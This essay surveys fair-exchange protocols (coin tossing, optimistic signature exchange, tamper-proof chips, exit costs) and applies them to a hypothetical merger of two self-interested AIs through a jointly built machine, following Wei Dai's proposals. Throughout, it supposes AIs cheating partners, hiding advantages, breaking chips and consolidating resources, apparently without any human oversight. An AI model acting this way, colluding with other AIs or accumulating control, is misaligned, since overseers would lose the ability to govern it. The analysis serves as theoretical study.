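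Clocks do help with coin tossing. In another of Boneh and Naor's protocols, A sends a timed commitment to a random bit, B has to reply promptly with a bit of its own, and A then opens the commitment. The result depends on whether the bits match. If A refuses to open the commitment, B can force it open, so A cannot escape an unwelcome result. B cannot cheat either, because forcing the commitment open might take hours and B's reply is due long before that. The protocol takes three messages and has negligible bias. Cleve's theorem does not rule this out, because its proof assumes that a cheating party has time to work out its own default output before deciding whether to send its next message.

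The same protocol would not make a password swap fair. If A sent B a time-locked password, B could send nothing back, wait a few hours and open it. The coin toss works because A's random bit is worth nothing to B by itself.

### Hiding the decisive round

Without clocks, the best way to protect a coin toss is to keep the parties from knowing when the result arrives. *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* (Moran, Naor and Segev, 2009) showed how to do this almost as well as Cleve's theorem allows.

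Their protocol is easiest to follow with an honest dealer. The dealer tosses a coin to decide the result and secretly picks one of *r* rounds at random. In every round, the dealer gives a bit to A and then one to B. These are unrelated random bits until the chosen round, when the dealer starts giving both parties the result of the coin toss. If one party quits, the other outputs the last bit it received.

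If A cheats by quitting before the chosen round, B outputs a random bit that A knows nothing about. If A quits after that round, B already has the result. A gains only by quitting during the chosen round, after receiving its own bit and before B receives one. But A's bit in that round looks like all the others, so A quits at the right moment with a probability of at most 1/*r*. Even then, B's old bit matches the result half the time, so the bias is at most 1/(2*r*). A can come very close to this bound by quitting the first time it sees a bit it does not want.

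A and B don't need the dealer. They can first run a joint computation that splits every bit on the dealer's list into two shares, gives one to each party and reveals nothing else. In each round, they swap that round's shares, along with tags that expose any tampering. If a cheating party aborts the joint computation, it has learned nothing, and the other party tosses its own coin.

The full version also picks at random which party learns the result first, which roughly halves the bias to 1/(4*r* − *c*), where *c* is a constant. Cleve's lower bound is 1/(8*r* + 2) when the parties always agree. With 1,000 rounds, the protocol's bias is about 0.025 per cent and the lower bound is about 0.012 per cent. The best earlier protocols had a bias on the order of 1/√*r*, which is about 3 per cent for 1,000 rounds.

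This works for coins because a decoy bit looks exactly like a real one, but it doesn't work for the key to an encrypted file. A could try each key on the file as it came in, see which one opened it, and quit before B received anything useful. Even and colleagues call such a secret recognisable, and think it pointless to swap secrets that the recipient could not recognise.

*Partial fairness in secure two-party computation* (Gordon and Katz, 2010) works out how far the approach extends beyond coin tossing. It compares a real protocol with an ideal one in which a trusted party collects both inputs and gives both parties their answers. The real protocol is 1/*p*-secure if no efficient test can tell the two apart with an advantage noticeably greater than 1/*p*. In effect, the protocol is completely fair except with probability 1/*p*.

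Moran and colleagues summarise Gordon and Katz's results in the 2015 journal version of their own paper. If at least one party has a limited number of possible inputs, the unfairness is at most proportional to that number divided by *r*, the number of rounds. If the number of possible answers is limited instead, it is at most proportional to that number divided by √*r*. For some functions with huge numbers of both inputs and answers, no protocol can be 1/*p*-secure for any *p* above 2. A swap of two 128-bit keys has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs on each side, so the first bound would guarantee nothing without more than 2¹²⁸ rounds. Partial fairness can therefore help when the inputs come from a modest range, but not when two parties swap keys.

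### A claim of strong fairness from 2023

The preprint *Two Party Fair Exchange* combines a hidden decisive round with a key that one party can find by brute force. The two parties, X and Y, first send each other their secrets under strong encryption, which in the paper's example would take 1,000 years to break. Each then makes a list of 12,000 slots and picks one at random. X puts the key to its secret in its chosen slot and a worthless key in each of the others. Y puts a copy of its own key in its chosen slot, encrypted weakly enough that X could break it in a month, and random data in the others. Each party then uses oblivious transfer to read the slot in the other's list that has the same number as the slot it chose in its own.

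The numbers match about once in 12,000 attempts. When they do, Y gets a working key and can read X's secret. X has the weakly encrypted copy of Y's key but cannot tell it from random data, so an honest Y then sends X the password for that copy. If the numbers don't match, Y shows X the worthless key as proof, and they start again with new keys. If Y cheats and stops replying after a match, X can infer from the silence that the numbers probably matched, and spend a month breaking the encryption.

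The preprint replaces the usual strong fairness with "computational strong fairness", under which it must be feasible for X to extract Y's secret exactly when it is feasible for Y to extract X's. An exchange can therefore count as fair when one party already has the other's secret and the other still needs a month of computing to extract theirs. By the usual standard, the exchange is unfair for that month, so the name overstates the protocol's fairness. The protocol does improve on gradual release in one respect, because nobody learns anything useful before the decisive attempt.

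The claim does not conflict with the impossibility results. Pagnia and Gärtner's proof does not cover protocols that make random choices, and Cleve's theorem requires a fixed limit on the number of rounds, which this protocol lacks. A cheat still has the kind of opening that Cleve's theorem would suggest. X reads its slot first, so it can quit immediately and spend a month trying to break what it found. Once in 12,000 times, X gets Y's secret while Y gets nothing. Y can also do harm by going silent after a failed attempt, because X may then waste a month on random data.

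The protocol also depends heavily on the estimate of X's computing power. If X is ten times slower than the parties assumed, recovering the key takes ten months. If X is secretly 1,000 times faster, it can break a weak copy in about 45 minutes. It could then check every attempt before letting Y read anything, and would expect to get Y's secret in about a year instead of 1,000 years. The preprint acknowledges that the number of rounds may make the protocol impractical.

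### What can be released in pieces

Gradual release only suits items that are nearly useless until they are nearly complete. The work needed to finish them must also shrink at a steady, known rate as more is released. Encryption keys and signatures can meet both conditions, but most valuable information does not. Half of a weapon design or half of a list of spies may be very valuable, and the rest may be impossible to calculate. The usual solution is to encrypt the whole file, send it, and release only the key gradually, as Even and colleagues do in a protocol for certified mail. The recipient then needs separate proof that the encrypted file is the one promised.

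An indivisible item cannot be released this way. Micali points out in *Fair Electronic Exchange with Invisible Trusted Parties* that every exchange must pass through a state in which only one party has what it wants. With keys, that state can be almost harmless because the party that is behind can compute the few bits it lacks, but a party waiting for a power station cannot obtain it by computing.

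An owner cannot get round this by gradually releasing the access codes to the power station, or the private key that controls a coin on a ledger. The owner still knows the codes or the key, and can change the locks or move the coin to a new key when the recipient is a day away from working out the last bits. Gradual release therefore works only for secrets that keep their value to the recipient while the sender still has a copy.

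An owner with many power stations could hand them over one at a time, taking turns with the other party. Each station would still be transferred whole, so whoever received one first could stop there. The other party could not use computing power to catch up, and the exchange would continue only while both expected to gain more from the remaining trades than from keeping what they had.

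## Self-interested agents and a third party on call, 1995 to 2006

In the 1990s, some computer scientists began to design exchanges in which neither party would ever gain by stopping early. Cryptographers had usually planned for a cheat who takes every chance to cheat, even when it leaves him worse off. A self-interested party cheats only when it expects to gain, so a protocol for such parties can leave chances to cheat as long as none of them would benefit the cheater.

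In *Toward a Formal Model of Fair Exchange*, Buttyán and Hubaux (2000) modelled exchange protocols as game trees. The tree branches wherever a party has to send a message, because it can send the right one, a wrong one or none. Each path ends in a score for each party. In their simplest scoring, a party gets 1 if it obtains the other's item and keeps control of its own, −1 if it loses its own and gets nothing, and 0 if the swap goes through or nothing changes hands. Some protocols ensure that an honest party never ends up with −1, while others allow it but leave the cheating party with no gain "apart from malicious joy". Two AIs could rely on a protocol that only makes cheating unprofitable if each was sure that the other would not hurt it for no gain.

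### Splitting a deal into portions

Sandholm and Lesser (1995), in *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems*, studied trades that no court or other authority enforces. They split the goods and the payment into portions so that, at every step, both parties gain more by completing the exchange than by leaving with what they have.

Suppose a seller has 14 units that cost it 5 each to supply and are worth 10 each to a buyer, and they agree on a total price of 105. If the seller delivers everything first, the buyer can save 105 by not paying, and if the buyer pays everything first, the seller can save 70 by not delivering. The table shows what happens if they split the deal into seven moves instead.

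| Move | The mover would save by leaving | The mover would give up by leaving | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays 40 | 105 | 140 | −35 |
| Seller delivers 8 units | 70 | 65 | 5 |
| Buyer pays 40 | 65 | 60 | 5 |
| Seller delivers 4 units | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Buyer pays 20 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Seller delivers 2 units | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Buyer pays 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Neither party can gain more than 5 by leaving. If leaving also brings each of them a loss slightly greater than 5, perhaps from having to set up a new identity, both will finish the deal. The deliveries shrink from 8 units to 4 to 2 because a party stays mainly for the business still to come, and less of it remains at each step. Smaller portions would reduce the gain from leaving further, but not to zero, because whoever makes the last payment or delivery gets nothing more in return.

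Sandholm and Lesser calculated the largest delivery and the largest payment that are safe at each point. They also gave a fast algorithm that finds a workable series of deliveries whenever one exists, if the value of each delivery doesn't depend on the others. When the values do depend on one another, no algorithm can do this in polynomial time, so the computing time can become impractical as the number of portions rises. An AI's resources would probably fall into this harder case, since a chip factory is worth little without the power station that supplies it.

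Sandholm later built the idea into eMediator, a server for electronic commerce, whose safe exchange planner divides a trade between anonymous parties into chunks.

### The exit-cost condition

In the example, the cost of setting up a new identity is an exit cost, which is what a party loses by leaving an exchange before it is complete. Sandholm and Wang's 2002 paper *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design* includes such costs in a general theory of when self-interested agents can exchange safely with a third party, without one, or with one that acts only if the exchange fails.

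Each step of an exchange changes who possesses what, and the exchange is complete when each party possesses what the deal allocates to it. Just before the last step, one party has everything the deal allocates to it, plus an item allocated to its partner. If it values that item at all and can leave without penalty, it will keep the item and leave. Its partner can foresee this and will not take the step before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so nothing changes hands. This resembles the last-message argument, but here the party that stops is acting only in its own interest, and the items can be physical goods as well as secrets.

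The remedy is to ensure that, at every step, the party whose turn it is would gain no more by leaving than its exit cost. This gain includes any expense it would avoid by leaving, such as shipping the last item.

In the running example, suppose that A hands over its resources first and B moves last. B would gain 60 by keeping everything, so it must lose at least 60 by leaving. At exactly 60, B does equally well either way, so a careful A would want B to lose more. A doesn't need to face a loss for leaving, because once B is sure to deliver, A gets 120 by handing over its resources and only 100 by keeping them.

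Finding something that would cost B 60 is hard. B could leave a deposit of that size with A, but A could then steal it. A neutral party could hold the deposit instead, or a ledger could enforce it automatically. A also has to know how large B's exit cost is, and B has an incentive to exaggerate it. If A is unsure whether the cost is above 60, it faces the same gamble as before and should go first only if it is more than 83 per cent confident. Sandholm and Wang addressed a related problem by designing a negotiation in which agents who do not know each other's costs can choose the best exchange method and have no incentive to misreport their own costs.

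Splitting the merger into portions would reduce the 60 only if whatever the joint machine has already received from both AIs keeps serving both, even after one of them leaves. Suppose this holds and each AI hands over its resources in ten equal portions. B can then take advantage only of A's latest portion, so its largest gain from leaving is 6. But splitting would not reduce the 60 in the running example, because a defector there ends up with everything the machine has received. B could wait for A's tenth portion and then leave with all ten.

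### One-way items

Sandholm and Wang found that what is possible also depends on whether the parties have, or can create, special kinds of items. One kind is a one-way item, which loses its value to the giver before the recipient can use it.

The standard example is a ripped digital coin, from a scheme Jakobsson published in 1995. The buyer splits a coin into two halves, neither of which can be spent alone, and gives one to the seller. The buyer can then no longer spend the coin anywhere else. The seller delivers the goods, and the buyer sends the other half. The buyer would save nothing by keeping that half, because it is worthless to the buyer.

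For the same reason, the buyer gains nothing by sending the second half. This is a weak equilibrium, in which neither party can do better by departing from the plan, but the buyer could depart from it without doing any worse. If sending the second half takes even a little effort, a self-interested buyer will not send it, and a seller who expects this will not deliver. A tiny penalty for quitting the exchange would be enough to make the buyer complete it.

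One-way items could work better in a merger. Suppose B could make all its resources useless to itself, and not yet useful to anyone else, until it sent a final code. B does this first, then A hands over its resources, and then B sends the code. If B stopped before sending the code, it would have only A's resources, worth 80 to it, instead of the 120 it would get from completing the merger. B therefore sends the code, and A can expect it to. B's incentive is strict because it still gains from the last step, unlike the coin's buyer, who already has the goods.

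However, B takes a big risk at the start. If A then does nothing, A still has 100 and B has nothing. A could also refuse to go on unless B accepted worse terms, and B might agree to almost anything that left it with more than zero. There is also no obvious way to do this to a power station. B could lock the control system with a code and destroy its own copy of half the code, but it could later install a new system.

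### Locking a reputation

Sandholm and Wang also proposed a new way to create an exit cost, which they called reputation locking. The parties lock their reputations before the exchange, and each gets its reputation back only by completing the deal. A cheat's reputation stays locked even if nobody complains, whereas an ordinary reputation system punishes a cheat only if the victim complains and others believe the complaint.

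The arrangement creates a new dependence if the partner holds the key. An honest trader could then lose its reputation because its partner is spiteful or crashes at the wrong moment.

A reputation is also worth only as much as the future business it brings. A shop that expects thousands more customers would lose far more by cheating one of them than it could steal. If A and B together control nearly everything, B has few future partners left after robbing A, so its reputation might be worth much less than 60. The lock could work among many AIs of similar strength, because a defector would need the others to keep trading with it.

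### Optimistic exchange

A third party can remove the gain from leaving an exchange, instead of imposing a loss for leaving. Buttyán and Hubaux analysed a certified e-mail protocol that works this way. The sender encrypts a signed message so that only the third party can open it, and the recipient sends the third party a signed receipt to get the message opened. The third party then makes the message available to the recipient and the proof of delivery available to the sender. Neither can do better than to collect its item, whatever the other does. But the third party has to handle every message, and all exchanges stop if it breaks down.

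Optimistic exchange involves the third party only if something goes wrong. In 1998, *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, by Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, described a protocol for swapping signatures that stand for valuable items, such as an electronic cheque and an airline ticket. Earlier optimistic protocols either needed items with a special structure or sometimes left a party with only an affidavit that the other owed it something. Asokan and colleagues wanted each party to get the actual signature, in the form that banks and airlines already used.

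Their protocol has five steps:

1. A and B exchange promises. A promise is a public number calculated from a secret number, with enough other information for the recipient to check that the secret would yield the agreed signature. Working backwards from the public number to the secret is not feasible.
2. A sends B its secret in an encrypted form that only the third party can open, and proves that the right secret is inside. A label on the encryption identifies the exchange and the secret that B has promised in return.
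3. B sends A its own secret, encrypted for the third party in the same way, with the same kind of proof.
4. A sends B its secret openly.
5. B sends A its secret openly.

If both parties are honest and the network works, they complete the exchange without contacting the third party. If something goes wrong, a party's options depend on how far the exchange has got.

If A gets no satisfactory answer in step 3, it can ask the third party to cancel. Only A can do this, because the label contains a value that A calculated from a random number, and A proves its identity by revealing that number. B doesn't need to cancel, because it can stop before step 3 without having given anything away.

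**Completing for B.** If B has taken step 3 but does not receive A's secret, it sends the third party A's encrypted secret and its own secret unencrypted. The third party checks that A has not cancelled and that B's secret is the one named on the label. It then decrypts A's secret for B and stores B's secret for A to collect.

If A has taken step 4 but does not receive B's secret, it can complete the exchange by sending the third party B's encrypted secret and the random number. If the exchange has not been cancelled, the third party decrypts the secret, gives it to A and refuses any later request to cancel.

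The third party records its first decision and never reverses it, so neither A nor B can get it to cancel the exchange for one of them and complete it for the other. If A asks to cancel just after B has asked for completion, the third party gives A the secret that B left with it.

The proofs in steps 2 and 3 prevent a party from encrypting rubbish, and a small example shows how they work. Let A's secret be 7. Its public number is the remainder when 2⁷, or 128, is divided by 23, which is 13. A picks a random mask, say 9, and encrypts it for the third party. The public number of the mask is the remainder of 2⁹, which is 6. A commits itself to both the encrypted mask and the 6 by sending B a digital fingerprint of them. B now tosses a coin to choose one of two tests:

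- A reveals the mask and how it encrypted it, and B repeats the calculation to see whether A did it properly.
- A sends the encrypted mask and the sum of the mask and the secret. The sum is 16, which A can reduce to 5, because 2¹¹ leaves a remainder of 1. B calculates that 2⁵ leaves 9, checks that 13 × 6 = 78 also leaves 9, and compares the result with the fingerprint.

In the second test, B learns the sum but cannot work out the secret without the mask. The third party could open the mask and subtract it from the sum, which gives 5 − 9 = −4, or 7 after adding 11. A and B run the test 40 times with new masks. To pass with a false encryption, A would have to guess all 40 of B's coin tosses, a chance of about one in a trillion. With real keys, the whole proof takes about four kilobytes.

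The protocol also needs no deadlines, unlike earlier optimistic protocols. Either party can stop waiting whenever it chooses and ask the third party for a final answer. The third party must be honest and eventually answer, but messages can take any length of time. Pagnia and Gärtner's proof for slow networks does not apply because it assumes there is no third party.

### What a third party can put right

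A third party that steps in after a cheat has disappeared must either reproduce the missing item or revoke the one the cheat received.

Asokan and colleagues made signatures reproducible by having each party first send the other an encrypted copy of its secret. A bank could make a payment revocable by agreeing to cancel it on the third party's instructions. Two AIs could use encrypted copies for designs, plans and decryption keys. Encrypted copies of a factory's access codes would work only if B could not change the codes after encrypting them. Neither method would secure the factory itself unless the third party could seize it.

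The third party must also be honest. Asokan and colleagues show how the two parties can disguise their secrets so that the third party learns nothing useful when both of them are honest. They also mention a related contract-signing protocol in which a cheating third party will eventually be caught. That may be too late for merging AIs, because if the third party helped B take all of A's resources, A could expose them both without getting anything back.

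Where these conditions hold, the third party changes the incentives even if nobody calls it. If B leaves after receiving A's resources, A gets B's resources from the third party, so B's gain of 60 disappears. B could still cause A the trouble and expense of calling the third party, and might do so if it gained even slightly from the delay.

### The price of waiting

The third party saves work only if the parties prefer not to call it. In *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* (2003), Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues call a party optimistic if it acts on this preference, waiting for its partner's next message when it could already contact the third party. They proved that in every optimistic protocol that is fair and lets each party end the exchange without its partner's help, the partner of an optimistic party has an advantage at some point, meaning that it can choose whether the exchange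 succeeds or fails.

The proof concerns a run in which A is optimistic and nobody calls the third party. At some point, A sends B the first message that gives B any chance of getting A's signature. Just before that, B must have been able to prevent A from getting B's signature, since B must always have a way out. B can still do so after receiving the message, because A sent it only to B and not to the third party. But B can now also get A's signature by following the protocol, because A is willing to wait for B. B can therefore either complete the exchange or make it fail.

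Chadha and colleagues stress that the optimistic party is at a disadvantage whether it goes first or second. In Asokan, Shoup and Waidner's protocol, for example, once B has taken step 3, A can either ask the third party to open B's secret or ask it to cancel, claiming that B never answered. B can end this choice by going to the third party straight away, but the longer B waits, the longer A has to decide.

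Chadha and colleagues illustrate the result with a stockbroker who offers to sell a customer 1,000 shares at 50 each. After committing to buy, the customer must wait for the broker's final message and cannot use the money elsewhere. If another client offers the broker the shares at 49.50, the broker buys them, completes the sale and makes 500. If the price rises to 51, she cancels by telling the third party that the customer never replied. The exchange is still fair in the technical sense, because either both have a signed contract or neither does, but the customer has given the broker a free option.

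In a merger, the advantage would let A choose only between completing the deal, which would leave both with 120, and cancelling it, which would leave both with 100. Normally A would complete it, but the figures can change while B waits. If A made a discovery that raised the value of its resources to 130, it could cancel, but if things turned out badly for A, B would still be bound to the old terms. Two AIs could shorten the delay by calling the third party quickly, though the more often they called it, the less they would gain from keeping it in reserve.

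Since no optimistic protocol can remove the advantage, Chadha and colleagues argue that a protocol can at best prevent a party from proving to outsiders that it has the advantage. Cryptographers call such a protocol abuse-free. The broker could still choose whether to sell, but she couldn't use proof of the customer's commitment to get a better price from a rival buyer. This would help B if several AIs were looking for merger partners and A could otherwise use B's offer to bargain with C, but not if A were the only other AI left.

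### Chips in place of the third party

If no outsider is trustworthy or strong enough, the parties could use tamper-proof chips in their own machines as the third party. Avoine and colleagues studied such chips in 2005. The chips run certified software and encrypt their messages to one another, but an owner can block any message that passes through its computer.

The protocol has three phases. In the first, the chips send each other the items, check them against their descriptions and keep them locked inside. One chip also picks a random number and sends it to the others. In the second phase, the chips exchange meaningless messages for that number of rounds. In the third, they agree on whether to release the items to their owners. The messages in the second and third phases are all encrypted and the same size, so an owner watching the traffic cannot tell when the third phase begins.

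If an owner blocks a message during the fake rounds, the chip that misses it aborts and stops sending messages. By the end of the next round, all the other chips have aborted too, and nobody gets anything. An owner can cheat only by starting to block messages in one of the first two rounds of the agreement phase. The owner's chip may then release the partner's item while the partner's chip releases nothing.

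Moran and colleagues hid the decisive round of a coin toss in a similar way, but their method fails for encryption keys because a cheat can test each key as it arrives. The chips prevent such testing because an owner sees nothing until its chip releases the item.

Avoine and colleagues also worked out the best way to choose the number of fake rounds. Two rounds are vulnerable, so one guess would cover two neighbouring numbers. To prevent this, they use only even numbers, all equally likely, from 0 up to some maximum κ. The chance of an unfair result is then at most 2/(κ + 2), with κ/2 fake rounds on average. If κ is 198, there are 100 possible numbers, so a cheat succeeds at most 1 per cent of the time and the parties run an average of 99 fake rounds.

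This minimises the success rate of a cheat who doesn't mind if the exchange fails. A self-interested B could instead follow the protocol honestly and hope that the fake rounds reach the maximum number. If the exchange finishes earlier, B has its 120. If the maximum is reached, B knows that the next two rounds are the vulnerable ones, and it can block the messages and take 180. Raising the maximum makes this rarer, but when it happens, only an exit cost of 60 would stop B.

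The chips can prevent this by using a random number of fake rounds with no maximum. Suppose that before every pair of rounds there is a 1 in 5 chance that the agreement phase begins, however many fake rounds have already passed. If B blocks messages, it has a 1 in 5 chance of getting 180, and otherwise both parties keep their 100. This gives B 116 on average, which is less than the 120 it gets by finishing, so B never expects to gain by cheating, even without an exit cost. In this example, any chance below 1 in 4 would be enough.

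The change makes a reckless cheat more dangerous. With a 1 in 5 chance, there are 8 fake rounds on average, and a B that did not care about failing could cheat A 20 per cent of the time, compared with at most about 11 per cent under the scheme of Avoine and colleagues with the same average. But fake rounds take few resources, and with a 1 in 1,000 chance and about 2,000 fake rounds on average, even a reckless B would succeed only 0.1 per cent of the time.

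The protocol has other weaknesses that more rounds would not fix. It needs a known limit on message delays, because a chip has to decide when a message is missing. It can't give two parties perfect fairness unless the chips have a connection that neither owner can cut. Garbinato and Rickebusch point out that in an exchange among more than two parties, nothing can prevent two cheats from passing their items to each other, so a protocol can protect only the honest parties.

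Most importantly, the protocol works only if the chips stay tamper-proof. After the first phase, A's secrets are inside a chip on B's premises. If B can open the chip, B gets them at once, however many fake rounds there are. Avoine and colleagues had commercial products in mind, such as IBM's secure coprocessor and the security chips in its laptops, and assumed that the owners could not break them. Two AIs would have to make the same assumption about an opponent that has vast resources and could gain access to 100 units of value by breaking the chip. They would also have to agree on who should build the chips.

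## The proposal that AIs merge through a machine they build together, 2008 to 2018

Two AIs that could not agree on who should build their chips might build a device together, each watching the other's work. In 2009, Dai proposed building the joint machine itself this way. The idea grew out of discussions on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists two of his messages there, *prove your source code* (14 July 2008) and *trade or merge?* (16 July 2008), and a longer post on the forum LessWrong (31 July 2009).

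### Why AIs might merge instead of trading

Dai began with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they must pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, the expense of getting managers and employees to serve the owners' interests. A company bears agency costs for as long as it exists, whereas two AIs would only have to check their successor once, while building it. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might keep merging until only one was left. He thought that minds that can only rewrite themselves to share a goal might stop at two groups, because no trusted third party would be left to enforce their agreement.

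Two months later, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, found cases in which AIs would refuse to merge even if nobody could cheat. One AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each scores 1 if at least 60 per cent of the universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or split the universe in half. A joint machine that maximised the average of their scores would pursue whichever goal had the slightly better chance, so the AI with the other goal would not agree to merge. Both might accept a coin toss, but a machine that maximises an average has no reason to toss one, because a mixture of two options never scores higher than the better option.

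Different beliefs can cause the same trouble. Two AIs find a locked safe, and each is 90 per cent sure it knows the combination, but their guesses differ. Trying a combination costs 2, and each AI values the contents at 3. Acting alone, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from its own guess, so it goes ahead. A joint machine that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 per cent chance, expect only 1.35, and leave the safe shut. Each AI would therefore expect to lose by merging. By 2009 Dai had given up the fixed average in favour of cooperative game theory, which studies what parties can achieve when they can make binding agreements.

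### Secure joint construction

An AI can send another AI a program and claim to be running it, but the recipient has no easy way to check. Tim Freeman, another contributor to SL4, suggested that the AI could have itself replaced:

1. A and B set up a construction process that both of them can monitor.
2. They build a new machine, and B watches to make sure that it runs the program A has promised to run.
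3. A shuts down and gives the new machine all its resources.

B never has to examine A. It knows what the new machine runs because it watched the whole construction.

Dai pointed out in 2009 that this procedure would become a merger if B also shut down and gave the new machine all its resources, and the machine ran a program that both AIs had agreed on. He called the technology "secure joint construction". He also conjectured that merging and reading each other's source code make exactly the same kinds of cooperation possible. He reasoned that AIs able to read each other's code would probably all adopt one decision procedure, and would then amount to a single machine spread over several places.

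A commenter asked what a merger would add, since two AIs that act on an agreement already form a single distributed process. Dai answered that a merger transfers control of each AI's resources to a single program. He compared it to two people who program a robot together and hand over their property to it before they die. The danger in both cases is that one party could help with the programming and then keep what it had agreed to hand over.

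### The atomic-transfer objection and the fallback rule

Another commenter raised this danger in the discussion of the 2009 post. Suppose A and B are each to be replaced by a new version that honours their agreement. The commenter argued that A's new version should not give up any of A's goals unless authority passes from both old versions to both new ones in a secure atomic transfer, one that happens completely or not at all. The commenter could not see how such a transfer was possible, because one AI has to go first, just as one of two people who agree to end a phone call on the count of three has to hang up first.

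Dai replied that the transfer does not have to be atomic if a half-finished one does no harm. A and B can give the joint machine a fallback rule. If only one of them hands over its resources, the machine acts exactly as that AI would have acted, so that AI is no worse off for having handed them over. The machine carries out the agreed plan only when it has received both sets of resources.

The commenter answered that the point had always been for a new version to behave like the old one until the other side had been replaced too. Their positions were now close, but Dai still preferred one machine to two, because separate machines would have to solve problems such as recognising friends and reaching agreement over a network.

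### The merge game

A third participant turned the proposal into a formal game, called the merge game. It can be built from any ordinary two-player game, such as the choice between handing over and keeping in the running example. Each player names a plan for both players and a fallback move for itself. If they name the same plan, they get its result; otherwise, each makes its fallback move.

The participant compared this with a game in which the players swap source code. In such a program game, each player submits a computer program that can read the other's code before choosing a move, as AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) explains. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* traces the idea to work by McAfee in 1984 and gives the simple example of a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects.

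The discussion established that a result can be an equilibrium of the merge game exactly when it gives each player at least its security level, the most that player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In an equilibrium, neither player gains by changing its choice alone. A player offered less than its security level would do better to reject the plan. When both are offered at least that much, each can choose a fallback that holds the other down to its security level, so neither gains by rejecting the plan.

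In the running example, each AI can guarantee itself 100 by keeping everything. The merger that gives each AI 120 is an equilibrium if both name it as their plan and choose "keep everything" as their fallback. The result in which A gets 0 and B gets 180 is not an equilibrium, because A would do better by keeping everything. But a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of the fair merger and a 10 per cent chance of 0 for A and 180 for B is an equilibrium, because it gives A 108 and B 126 on average. The merge game shows that AIs could enforce many bargains, including lopsided ones, but it doesn't determine which one they would choose.

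Lotteries need a random result that neither side can control. One participant suggested that each player in the program game could supply a random number, and the remainder of their sum after division by a fixed number would determine the result. Dai noticed that this works only if the players supply their numbers simultaneously, since otherwise the second player can choose a number that gives the result it wants. This is the coin-tossing problem to which Cleve's theorem applies. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* reports a related limit on programs that decide by simulating each other. They cannot reach every result that program games allow unless they share a source of randomness.

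A joint machine could toss the coin itself, which would also settle the case of the paperclips and the staples. But it would have to wait until it held both AIs' resources, because an AI that lost an earlier toss would know that the machine was going to pursue the other AI's goal, and would keep its resources.

Dai then added a step to the merge game. After the AIs have built the machine, each player decides whether to hand over its resources. He thought this would obviously make no difference, because the players could program the machine to make the fallback moves if one of them held back. He had already described such a step to a sceptic who wanted a model precise enough to run on a computer. In that version, a construction service receives a program from each player and builds one machine for every distinct program. A player may then give its resources to a machine, which makes all that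 player's moves from then on. If both players submit a program that cooperates when everyone has handed over their resources and defects otherwise, neither gains by holding back.

### Testing the rule on the running example

The original example assumed that the joint machine had no instructions for a failed handover. If the machine has a fallback rule that works perfectly, the table changes as follows, with A's result again listed first.

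| | B hands over | B keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| A hands over | 120, 120 | 100, 100 |
| A keeps everything | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |

If A hands over its resources first and B keeps everything, the machine uses A's resources for A's goals, so A still has 100. B also has 100, instead of the 180 it could have had without the rule. B can get 120 by handing over its own resources, so it will. A can foresee this, but going first would be safe even if A had no idea what B would do. Without the rule, going first made sense for A only if it was more than 83 per cent confident that B would follow.

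So Dai was right that the extra step changes nothing, as long as the machine can do as well for A as A could have done for itself. This is assumed in the merge game, because a player whose plan fails keeps everything it started with. In practice, A has already shut down and moved its resources, and it may lose something if B does not do the same.

If this loss is *L* and the probability that B hands over is *p*, going first is worth 120*p* + (100 − *L*)(1 − *p*) to A. This is more than 100 when *p* is greater than *L*/(20 + *L*). If A would lose 5, it needs to be more than 20 per cent confident that B will hand over. If it would lose 20, it needs to be more than 50 per cent confident. If it would lose the full 100, the threshold is 83 per cent, as in the original case.

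If there were no fallback rule, B could gain 80 from A's handover without completing its own, but only 20 by completing the merger. B will therefore hand over its resources if the rule keeps more than 60 of that 80 out of its reach. Otherwise, B will keep them, even though the machine follows its instructions perfectly.

### What the rule protects and what it cannot undo

The fallback rule protects assets that the machine really controls. Coins on a ledger qualify once A has moved them to a key that only the machine holds. A power station qualifies if the machine runs it and can defend it as well as A could. B could still attack the station, just as it could before the handover.

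Secrets are different because the machine can't make B forget anything B learned during the process, although it can go on using A's designs and plans for A's benefit. B might learn a good deal from the construction alone, since the machine needs A's goals and methods to act exactly as A would have acted, and B has inspected the machine. A could load this part in sealed form, but B would then have to approve a machine containing a program B couldn't read.

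AIs might also have to reveal secrets before they start building. In a later forum debate, one participant supposed that the terms of a merger would depend on which AI would win a war. An AI with a hidden advantage would want better terms but would weaken the advantage by revealing it. The participant suggested that the other AI could build a successor that was visibly committed to improving the terms once it had seen the evidence. Another participant objected that showing this commitment would expose the second AI's code and whatever that AI was hiding. The two might then need to give a neutral arbiter control of all their resources before they could bargain, so in effect they would merge before negotiating. If the talks failed, no fallback rule could make the AIs forget what they had learned about each other.

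The rule can't restore lost time either. The machine needs a deadline after which it treats B as having failed. If the deadline is short, an honest B with many factories to transfer may miss it. If it is long and A's resources sit idle, A falls behind while B carries on as before. The AIs could reduce this loss by having the machine work for A until B's resources arrive, but B could still use the time to see whether the merger remained a good deal for it.

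### The joint machine as a trusted third party

Dai presented joint construction as a way for AIs to enforce agreements without a trusted third party. But by the definition used in fair exchange, the joint machine is a trusted third party, because both AIs rely on it to follow agreed rules. A and B know its program, as Pagnia and colleagues require of such a party, and it is available as long as it keeps running. It also has an unusual kind of leverage, because it can protect A with A's own resources, without having to seize anything from B.

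Dai's reply therefore does not contradict the impossibility results, which apply to two parties who can rely only on each other's messages. It also suggests, in answer to his 2008 question, that when only two groups remain, they can build a third party themselves.

Neither AI gives up its resources until they have finished the machine, so building it doesn't simply recreate the original problem. If B walks away during construction, A loses little more than time and its share of the materials. B can profit from cheating at this stage only by hiding a flaw that A fails to find, so A now has to judge whether the machine is sound rather than whether B will deliver.

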